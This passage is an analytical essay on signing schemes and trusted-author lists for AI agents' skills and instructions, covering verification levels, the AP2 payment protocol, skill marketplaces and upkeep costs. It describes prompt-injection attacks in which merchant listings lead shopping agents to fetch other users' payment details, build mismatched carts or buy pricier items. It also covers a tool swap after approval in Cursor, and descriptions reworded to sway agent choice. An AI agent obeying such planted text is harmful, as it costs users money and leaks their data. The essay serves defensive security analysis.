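After a skill has loaded, its verification level determines how often the gate prompts a person. Metere distinguishes actions that the program can undo, such as a file edit held in memory, from irreversible ones, such as sending an email or a payment.

| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person approves each one |
| Declared | The signer's examination | Declared ones run without asking |
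| Tested | The signer's examination and a test against hostile agents | The same, and the program stops if its log doesn't match what changed |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof | The same as for tested skills |

The paper is inconsistent about how the gate handles capabilities that a skill hasn't declared. In one passage the gate refuses them outright, while in another a person can approve them.

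Metere justifies the levels by arguing that people who must approve every action soon approve without reading. Harmless warnings about changed keys would teach Bob the same habit. He might answer more carefully if he were asked less often, but at the "declared" level, Carol's declaration replaces his approval of each payment. Metere's rule that a signature alone isn't enough also protects Bob less here than it seems to, because the level is a field in the manifest that Carol signs. If she has the right to claim "declared", one signature from her both identifies the skill and turns off the questions. Most of the protection then depends on who is on the list and what rights they have.

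If someone steals Carol's key while the agent is running, the agent should drop the skills she signed. Metere writes that this problem with the list needs more work.

### What Metere built and tested

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a working implementation of the design, a modified version of OpenClaw. In its strict setting, the program rejects any add-on without a valid signature from a listed signer. In its default setting, it only warns about unsigned add-ons and lets the signer list change after start-up. The program chooses the setting by reading an environment variable at start-up, which is hard to reconcile with the rule in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that no environment variable may disable the lock.

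The software comes with 130 add-on folders, 28 of which have a signed manifest. Most of the others connect to cloud services, and the project left them unsigned so that the strict setting would reject them.

The software has 356 automated tests, 95 of which simulate attacks, including forged signatures and attempts to alter the locked list. The tests are good evidence that the code follows its rules, but they can't show whether a firm would put the right people on the list.

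*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reports two evaluations. In the first, Metere ran 27,000 simulations and compared the log of approved actions with the actual changes to a set of files. The comparison raised no false alarms and caught all the faults Metere had inserted, which was close to guaranteed because it is defined to detect those four kinds of fault. In the second, ten families of language models produced 9,724 requests, about half of them attacks. The open version of the software blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate requests. A fuller version with a behaviour monitor blocked 80.2% of the attacks and 0.6% of the legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to attacks that turned out harmless, such as malformed requests, and reports that the software caught every real fault.

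No people took part in either evaluation. In the first, the program approved every irreversible action automatically, so the results don't show whether verification levels make human approval more careful. No outside author submitted a skill or applied to join the list.

### A list of one and a list of many

In Signed-Prompt, *Encrypted Prompt* and A2AS, the user or the application is the only signer, so the trusted-author list has one entry. The software can create that entry during installation and replace it at any time. Nobody has to confirm a key fingerprint by phone or decide whether to trust a stranger. A single programmer can maintain the whole scheme, so PGP's poor record is only weak evidence against it.

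But a list that contains only Bob covers only his own instructions. To act on a signed request from Alice, or to use an order-tracking skill from Grace, the supplier, Bob's agent has to accept an author from outside the application.

| Scheme | What the signature or mark covers | Who applies it | What checks it | Whose signatures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | Sensitive words in the user's request | The application | The language model | One user's |
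| *Encrypted Prompt* | The user's current permissions | The user's device | Ordinary code | One user's |
| A2AS | Any text the model reads | The application | Ordinary code | The application's own |
| Prompts with descent | Each step, its origin and its policy | The agent | Ordinary code | Those of agents in a registry |
| Signed skills | A skill and its manifest | An author or reviewer | Ordinary code | Those of signers in a locked list |

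Prompts with descent fall in between. The registry has many entries, but each is an agent that an administrator could enrol during setup, much as an employer issues certificates with staff accounts.

Signed skills can come from anyone, so they need a real list of authors. Even if Grace signs her skill correctly, Bob's agent will reject it at step 2 because her key isn't in the list. Bob has two ways to use it. He can confirm that the key is hers, decide her clearance and the level she may claim, add the entry and restart the agent. Or Carol can review the skill and sign it with her own key. The second way keeps the list short, but Carol has to review every update, since any change to the content breaks her signature. It is also closer to Metere's paper, which assumes that a firm signs the skills it has selected itself and that skills from outside registries come without that signature.

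Metere specifies carefully how the program should use and protect the list but mostly takes its contents as given. The design does not cover attackers who have stolen the operator's signing key, and *enclawed* relies on the organisation that installs it to tie keys to people's identities. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which develops the "formal" level, requires a signature from a listed signer "authorised to attest at that level", so somebody must also decide who is competent to certify a proof.

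*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about who would vouch for authors. In its protocol for agents from different organisations, skill distributors issue a signed credential for each skill, tied to the particular agent that holds it, and a registry can add its endorsement. Bob's agent could then accept a few distributors and registries instead of many authors. S/MIME relies on certification authorities in a similar way, and both schemes leave open which authorities to accept. Zou and colleagues call *InterSAGE* a positioning paper and defer benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications.

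*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a system modelled on Sigstore as future work. With such a system, Bob would still need a list of trusted authors, but it would contain account names instead of keys.

None of the evaluations of these schemes tested whether real users could maintain a list or whether outside authors would sign.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

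Payments show what remains even when every signer is genuine. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, requires three signed statements, called mandates:

1. The user signs an intent, such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10".
2. The agent searches merchants' listings and fills a cart, and the chosen merchant signs it.
3. The user's wallet signs a payment for that cart.

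Anyone in the chain can verify that the user authorised a purchase and that nobody altered the cart. But as Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, no signature covers the agent's choice of what to put in the cart. The agent makes that choice after reading product descriptions written by the merchants.

In each of the three attacks tested, a merchant adds text to a listing. The first tells the agent to fetch another user's payment details, and the second tells it to build a cart that doesn't match what the user saw. The third gives no instruction but makes a factual claim about stock or how two products are related. For instance, it says that the cheaper shoe is an older model, and the agent picks the more expensive one. On the Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the attacks succeeded in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of trials, respectively.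 The third also worked on all seventeen Google models tested, but its success rate was only 1.2% on one of two models from other companies.

A signed-instruction scheme would help against the first two attacks, because the merchant's orders carry no signature from the user. It wouldn't help against the third, because the agent still reads unsigned text, and a false claim in that text is enough for the attack to work. A list of accepted merchants would help only if it excluded this one, because the merchant in these attacks is a real marketplace member with a verified identity.

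AP2's designers expected agents to be fooled by prompt injection, which their security document calls "infeasible" to prevent. The protocol relies on constraints that code checks before payment, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. Someone has to set these constraints, but AP2's sample agent for purchases that the user confirms has none, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. The sample agent for purchases without the user present does set an amount range and a list of payees.

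Louck and colleagues propose a defence that ties each payment lookup to the session that requested it and each cart item to the listing the agent saw. It blocked the first two attacks with no false positives. In the third, the cart matches the listing, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the intent didn't authorise. Stating a budget in the intent avoids these requests, but a more expensive pair of shoes within the budget would then presumably go through unnoticed.

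## Would people and firms keep trusted-author lists up to date?

Most signed-instruction schemes are still prototypes, but the agent products people already use have trust lists. These lists name folders, tool suppliers, catalogues or user accounts, and hardly any involve signatures. How people fill them in is the closest thing to evidence about how well a list of trusted authors would work.

### The lists in today's products

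The best-documented lists belong to programming tools. When a developer first opens a folder in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a prompt asks whether they trust the files' authors, but VS Code records the answer for the folder rather than for each author. Microsoft had previously added a separate permission prompt at each point where a project could run harmful code (Microsoft, 2021). Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that developers usually keep their work in one main folder, and that Microsoft designed the new prompt to appear much less often. If a developer trusts the main folder, that trust also covers every project they put there later, whoever wrote it.

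The same approach now covers AI agents. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises people to rely on this boundary until they have checked a project for malicious content, because an agent might read any file in it. A project can also include a list of tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra abilities such as searching a database. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that these servers can start without another prompt once a user has trusted the project. Microsoft tells users to review the list first, including changes other people make to it.

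Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the user to trust a new folder and then prompts separately about the tool servers the project lists. Anthropic notes that it skips the trust check when it runs from a script with nobody at the keyboard. OpenAI's agent Codex starts a trusted project's tool servers before the user types anything, according to Daniel Vaughan's independent blog post *Before the First Prompt* (2026). Codex is stricter about hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in a session. It stores a digest of each hook and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition.

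VS Code also keeps a list of trusted publishers. Since release 1.97, it has asked users to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install an extension from that publisher, as Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains.

Administrators fill another kind of list. A plugin is a bundle of add-ons for an agent, and a marketplace is a catalogue of plugins, which can include automatic updates (Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*). Anthropic has a setting that lets organisations restrict which marketplaces their staff can add to Claude Code. GitHub (2026) introduced a setting with the same name for its Copilot agent in June 2026, as a public preview. According to the security firm PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, Claude Code staff can use any marketplace if the administrator never sets the list, and none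 if the list is empty. Claude Code checks the list on updates as well as installations, so removing a marketplace also cuts off staff who added it earlier.

Some agents work on GitHub, where people start them by commenting on a project, so they need a rule for whose comments to obey. Anthropic's version accepts only people with write access, meaning permission to change the project's files, and ignores other bots by default, according to its documentation, *Security* (2026). The agent for OpenWrt, a project that makes software for internet routers, similarly responds only to the project's owners, members and collaborators, according to OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*.

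More than one person can contribute to many of these lists. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains that in Claude Code, Bob can write permissions for himself, his team can share a file through the project, and his employer can impose settings that override both. Bob can also add to his own file without opening it, because Claude Code saves a standing rule there when he answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again".

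### When an approved tool changes

An entry on any of these lists records a decision about something that can change later, and the program may not detect the change. In 2025, the code editor Cursor asked users to approve each tool server in a shared project once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor attached the approval to the server's name and never checked whether the settings behind that name had changed. Someone could add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its contents. Each time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new version without asking.

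According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or access to the file on the victim's computer. That rules out complete strangers, but not a dishonest colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. In the researchers' tests, the new version prompted the user again after any change, even an added space.

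The correction closes the security hole but adds approval prompts. If ten developers share a project and somebody edits the tool settings once a week, Cursor will show 10 × 52 = 520 prompts a year, and ten people will judge each edit separately. Nearly all the edits will be harmless, so the developers will learn the same lesson Bob learned from changed keys. One person reviewing each edit for the whole team would do a tenth of the work and probably do it better.

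Agent skills largely still work as Cursor did before July 2025. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a user's approval attaches to a skill's identity, not to a version of its content, and lasts for all future sessions. If the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, later changes the skill, the new version is already approved.

Signatures would stop a stranger's edit to a skill, but not a harmful edit by the skill's own author. Requiring a new approval for every version would catch that too, but people would again face frequent approval requests.

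| List | Who fills it | What an entry names | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted folders in VS Code | The user | A folder | Changed tool settings can take effect without a new prompt |
| Hooks in Codex | The user | One exact definition | Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it |
| Tool servers in Cursor, since July 2025 | The user | The exact settings | Cursor asks again |
| Installed skills | The user | The skill | The new content inherits the approval |
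| Extension publishers in VS Code | The user | A publisher | VS Code asks only at the first installation from that publisher |
| Allowed marketplaces | An administrator | A marketplace | New plugin versions need no new entry |
| People who may start an agent on GitHub | The project's owners | An account | An account that loses write access can no longer start the agent |

### Skill marketplaces in 2026

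Most people find skills in a marketplace rather than choosing them because they know the author. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) lists about 36,000 skills on SkillsDirectory, 64,000 on ClawHub, 91,000 on Skills.sh and 288,000 on LobeHub in May 2026. *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only 56,804 from a July crawl of public GitHub repositories, so the larger totals may include many copies or skills stored elsewhere. Demand is also broad. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and reports that nine could load skills.

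According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publishing to a verified identity, and the major ones don't require a security review. They cite a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was stopped.

Some registries label their publishers. *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes one with a "verified" tier, which its maintainers assign by hand and reserve for Anthropic's official skills. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish in the other tier. The label never blocks an installation, because Saha and Hemanth want to respect users' choices and think restrictive package managers put people off. The label is therefore closer to a mark beside an email than to a list an agent enforces.

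ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, scans skills automatically. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills collected on 31 May 2026. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner.

The scanners disagreed mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 6.8% of the same skills but 75.3% of the 25,504 that ClawHub judged suspicious. A SkillSpector warning often means only that a skill could do a lot of damage if it went wrong, which is true of any skill that makes payments.

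This is a poor basis for an automatic list. If Bob's firm accepted only skills without a suspicious or malicious verdict, it would reject 38% of the marketplace, including many honest skills, and still let some harmful ones through. Saha and colleagues rebuilt a scanning process like ClawHub's and tested it on malicious skills they had reworded. Those skills escaped a blocking verdict in 36.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. Nobody yet knows how often ClawHub's own verdicts are right, because a language model produced them and the published data has no human judgments to compare them with.

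Skill signing has barely started. Koc and colleagues show it as a proposed step in ClawHub's checks, not yet built. NVIDIA calls its own skills "verified" only after it has scanned, reviewed, signed and documented them. One trusted-author entry for NVIDIA could therefore cover many skills, and the signature would record that somebody had examined them, as Carol's did in the invoice skill example.

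Even a careful publisher's signature doesn't rule out data leaks. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The tool worked, but it also kept documents from earlier requests and added them to later ones. If Bob scanned a salary sheet in the morning and an invoice in the afternoon, the afternoon request contained both. The tool's signature was valid, and the service was on the list of permitted destinations.

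A security program from Meta that restricts where tools can send data missed this leak in all 21 trials (three for each of seven configurations). With its strongest controls on, it did stop a cruder version that sent data to an unlisted address. Aun and colleagues wrote the malicious tool themselves, so the trials don't show how common such tools are. Their own defence gives each copy of a tool only the data that its destination may see, and they detected no leak in 153 attack runs. To use this defence, a firm has to label its data and decide which destination may receive what, which is another list to maintain.

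### Upkeep for 500 outside authors

Suppose a firm's agents accept signed instructions and skills from 500 people outside the firm. All the numbers here are illustrative. Every year, each author gets a new key, and 100 of the 500 leave and are replaced. Each change takes an employee ten minutes, which is enough to confirm a key by phone and edit the entry if the right person answers.

- 400 renewals, for the authors who stay
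- 100 removals, for those who leave
- 100 additions, for those who replace them

A firm that deals with 500 outside authors would make 600 changes to its list a year. At 10 minutes each, they take 100 hours, which costs €4,000 at €40 an hour. Filling the list initially takes another 83 hours. This is affordable for a firm of that kind.

Most of the time is spent on key renewals, which give the firm no new information about the authors. The firm can avoid this by listing account names instead of keys, as identity-based signing allows, or by having authors sign each new key with the old one. It can also list organisations and let each decide who signs on its behalf. Suppose the 500 authors work for 50 organisations, of which ten are replaced each year.

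| What an entry names | Renewals | Removals | Additions | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author's key | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | €4,000 |
| An author's account | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 | €1,333 |
| An organisation's key | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | €400 |

Entries for organisations probably need more care, because each one lets in more people. If checking an organisation took an hour instead of ten minutes, the last row would rise to 60 hours and the saving would shrink to 40. Skills look well suited to organisation entries, because Yin and colleagues' 56,804 skills came from only 1,133 repositories, an average of 50 each, and one organisation can own several repositories.

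Knowing when the list needs a change is a bigger problem than finding the hours to make it. If an author has a new key, the agent ignores their next message and they complain. If a new author is missing, somebody who wants their work done asks for an entry. But nobody complains if an author who has left is still listed, because the list does everything the remaining people need. So people will ask for 500 of the 600 changes, but not for the 100 removals, which matter most for security.

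Yearly keys partly make up for this, because a forgotten entry stops working when its key expires, while an entry for an account keeps working. If the firm misses half of the departures, its account list gains 50 entries a year for people who have left. After five years it has 250 of these beside 500 current ones, or a third of the list. The 400 renewals in the first row gave some protection against that.

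When a list entry names an organisation, the organisation has to keep track of who belongs to it. It has its own reasons to remove people who leave, but Bob's firm can't see whether it does.

### What the agent may obey

Even a perfectly maintained list helps only with instructions that authors sign. Suppose, again for illustration, that authors sign 5% of the legitimate instructions an agent receives from other people, and that people on the list wrote 80% of the signed ones. Out of 1,000 legitimate instructions, the agent would then carry out 40 (0.05 × 0.80 = 4%) and refuse 960.

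The 5% isn't especially pessimistic. People at Hannover signed 2.8% of their messages, and between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in four software registries came with an attestation.

Better upkeep would barely raise the share of instructions the agent could obey, which would be 5% even if the list included every signer. If authors instead signed 60% of their instructions and the list stayed as it was, the share would be 48%. While few people sign, a firm gains much more by persuading its correspondents to sign than by keeping its list complete.

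The firm has to decide how the agent handles the other 960. If the agent refuses them, Charlie is kept out, but the agent becomes nearly useless for this work, and somebody will switch the check off or copy the instructions into the agent by hand. The firm could instead allow a fallback, such as asking Bob to approve each unsigned instruction.

At one minute each, Bob spends 16 hours on the 960 approvals. Charlie's forgeries arrive in the same queue, since he has no reason to send anything the signature check would catch. If he sends five, Bob sees 965 requests, about one in 200 of them forged, and has to spot the forgeries himself. The signatures saved Bob from reviewing 40 genuine requests but did nothing to stop the attack. As with the yellow border in Johnny 2, the attacker picks the route with the weakest check.

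GitHub agents already have this problem. Anthropic's has a setting that lets people without write access use it, which the documentation marks as risky. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that a researcher found careless use of this setting could let attackers steal access tokens and gain further privileges. Project owners had good reason to use the setting, since people who report bugs in public software usually don't have write access.

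Another fallback is to have a model review the agent's actions instead of Bob. Claude Code's interactive sessions now normally start in a mode where a separate model does this and blocks actions it judges unsafe. The model doesn't get tired as Bob does, and its judgment doesn't depend on signatures. Microsoft warns that such reviews can make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying until a mistake works in his favour.

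Giving unsigned instructions less power is more promising than approving them faster. The agent could draft a reply to an unsigned request but not send it, or prepare a payment but not release it. Charlie could send unsigned requests too, but he would only get a draft. The firm then needs signatures only for the few actions that can do real damage, and it can require its own staff to sign those. The 4% figure would no longer matter much, because it counts all instructions equally.

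### Where agents have an advantage over email

Because a program checks every signature, one firm can benefit without waiting for others, but that doesn't make Grace sign. A large enough firm can refuse unsigned orders from its suppliers, much as Google did with bulk senders. Bob's firm can't impose that on Grace, who has bigger customers.

The best argument that trusted-author lists for agents will fare better than email signing is that platforms can supply identities. The owners of a GitHub project already maintain a list of people with write access, because nobody can work on the project without it. If an agent relies on that list, its users need no keys or fingerprints, and the agent stops trusting anyone who loses access. GitHub identifies people by an ordinary login instead of a signature, but this serves most of the same purpose.

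Relying on the platform's list works less well in some cases. The owners gave a volunteer write access so that she could correct the documentation, but the agent also takes orders from her. The list covers only people on the platform, so it leaves out Grace. On a skill marketplace, a GitHub account shows that two skills came from the same account, but not who controls it.

Agents could also do part of the upkeep. Skilldex reads a project's description, has a language model suggest skills with reasons, and asks the user to approve each one. A command-line option approves all the suggestions at once. Saha and Hemanth intended it for automated set-ups, but busy users are likely to use it too.

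An agent that suggests entries for Bob's list reads text written by people who want to be on it. Saha and colleagues had agents choose between two skills that did the same thing, one of which had a description reworded to attract agents. Averaged over four models, the agents picked the reworded one in 77.6% of trials. The agent's suggestion therefore partly reflects the publisher's advertising, and Bob may take it for an independent opinion.

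Removals are a safer job for an agent. It could notice that an author hasn't signed anything for a year, or that mail to their address bounces, and suspend the entry. If it is wrong, the author complains and Bob restores the entry. That would deal with the 100 changes that nobody asks for. The firm would still have to prevent Charlie from triggering a suspension and then, posing as the author, asking Bob to add him again with a new key.

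Short lists need little of this help. A firm that wants an agent to pay invoices may need signatures from only three or four of its own employees. At ten minutes a change, keeping the list current takes very little time. Colleagues notice when one of the signers leaves, and the firm can order them to sign.

### Households, small firms and large firms

**Households** probably won't maintain lists of outside authors. A list of ten authors, with the same proportions as for the 500, would need 12 changes a year, or two hours of work, but the benefit would be small because almost none of a family's correspondents sign anything. People will add entries by clicking "yes" when they need something and will rarely remove any. Yin and colleagues argue that users soon forget which skills they have installed. They are promoting a rival way of delivering skills and offer no measurements on this point,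 but it is plausible, given how easily people forget the apps on an old phone.

In practice, a household's list will come from the company that supplies its agent. Anthropic checks connectors, which link its products to other services, against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit their security. A supplier's list is still better than one the household fills in itself. The most useful entries would be the household's own accounts, which the supplier knows from their logins.

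**Small firms** are the hardest case. With 40 outside authors, Bob's firm would need 48 changes a year, which take eight hours and cost €320. That would be worth paying if the list prevented more than €320 of the €900 yearly loss in the earlier example of payment requests. But the job would fall to Bob, who also pays the bills, and removing authors from the list would be the first part he stopped doing. I expect such a firm to keep a list of its own few people who can order payments, especially if its email or accounting supplier derives the list from staff accounts. For Grace and the other suppliers, using the phone costs less than keeping a list.

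**Large firms** have the staff to keep trusted-author lists up to date, and they already maintain directories of employees and approved software. The settings for restricting marketplaces are aimed at them. But we can't tell from the existence of these settings how many administrators use them, and a firm that never changes them has no restriction.

Large firms also tend to use several agents. Microsoft says that Claude and Codex can't enforce the controls an employer sets for Copilot. When those controls apply, VS Code disables both agents unless an administrator permits them, so an employer that allows all three has to enter its rules in more than one place. The vendors may be moving toward a common format, since GitHub and Anthropic use the same name for the list of allowed marketplaces.

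Even a firm that does all this well will mostly list marketplaces and organisations. Someone whose job is approving suppliers can judge 50 organisations, but not the 500 people who write for them. Those organisations will keep the lists of individual authors, and the firm won't be able to read them.
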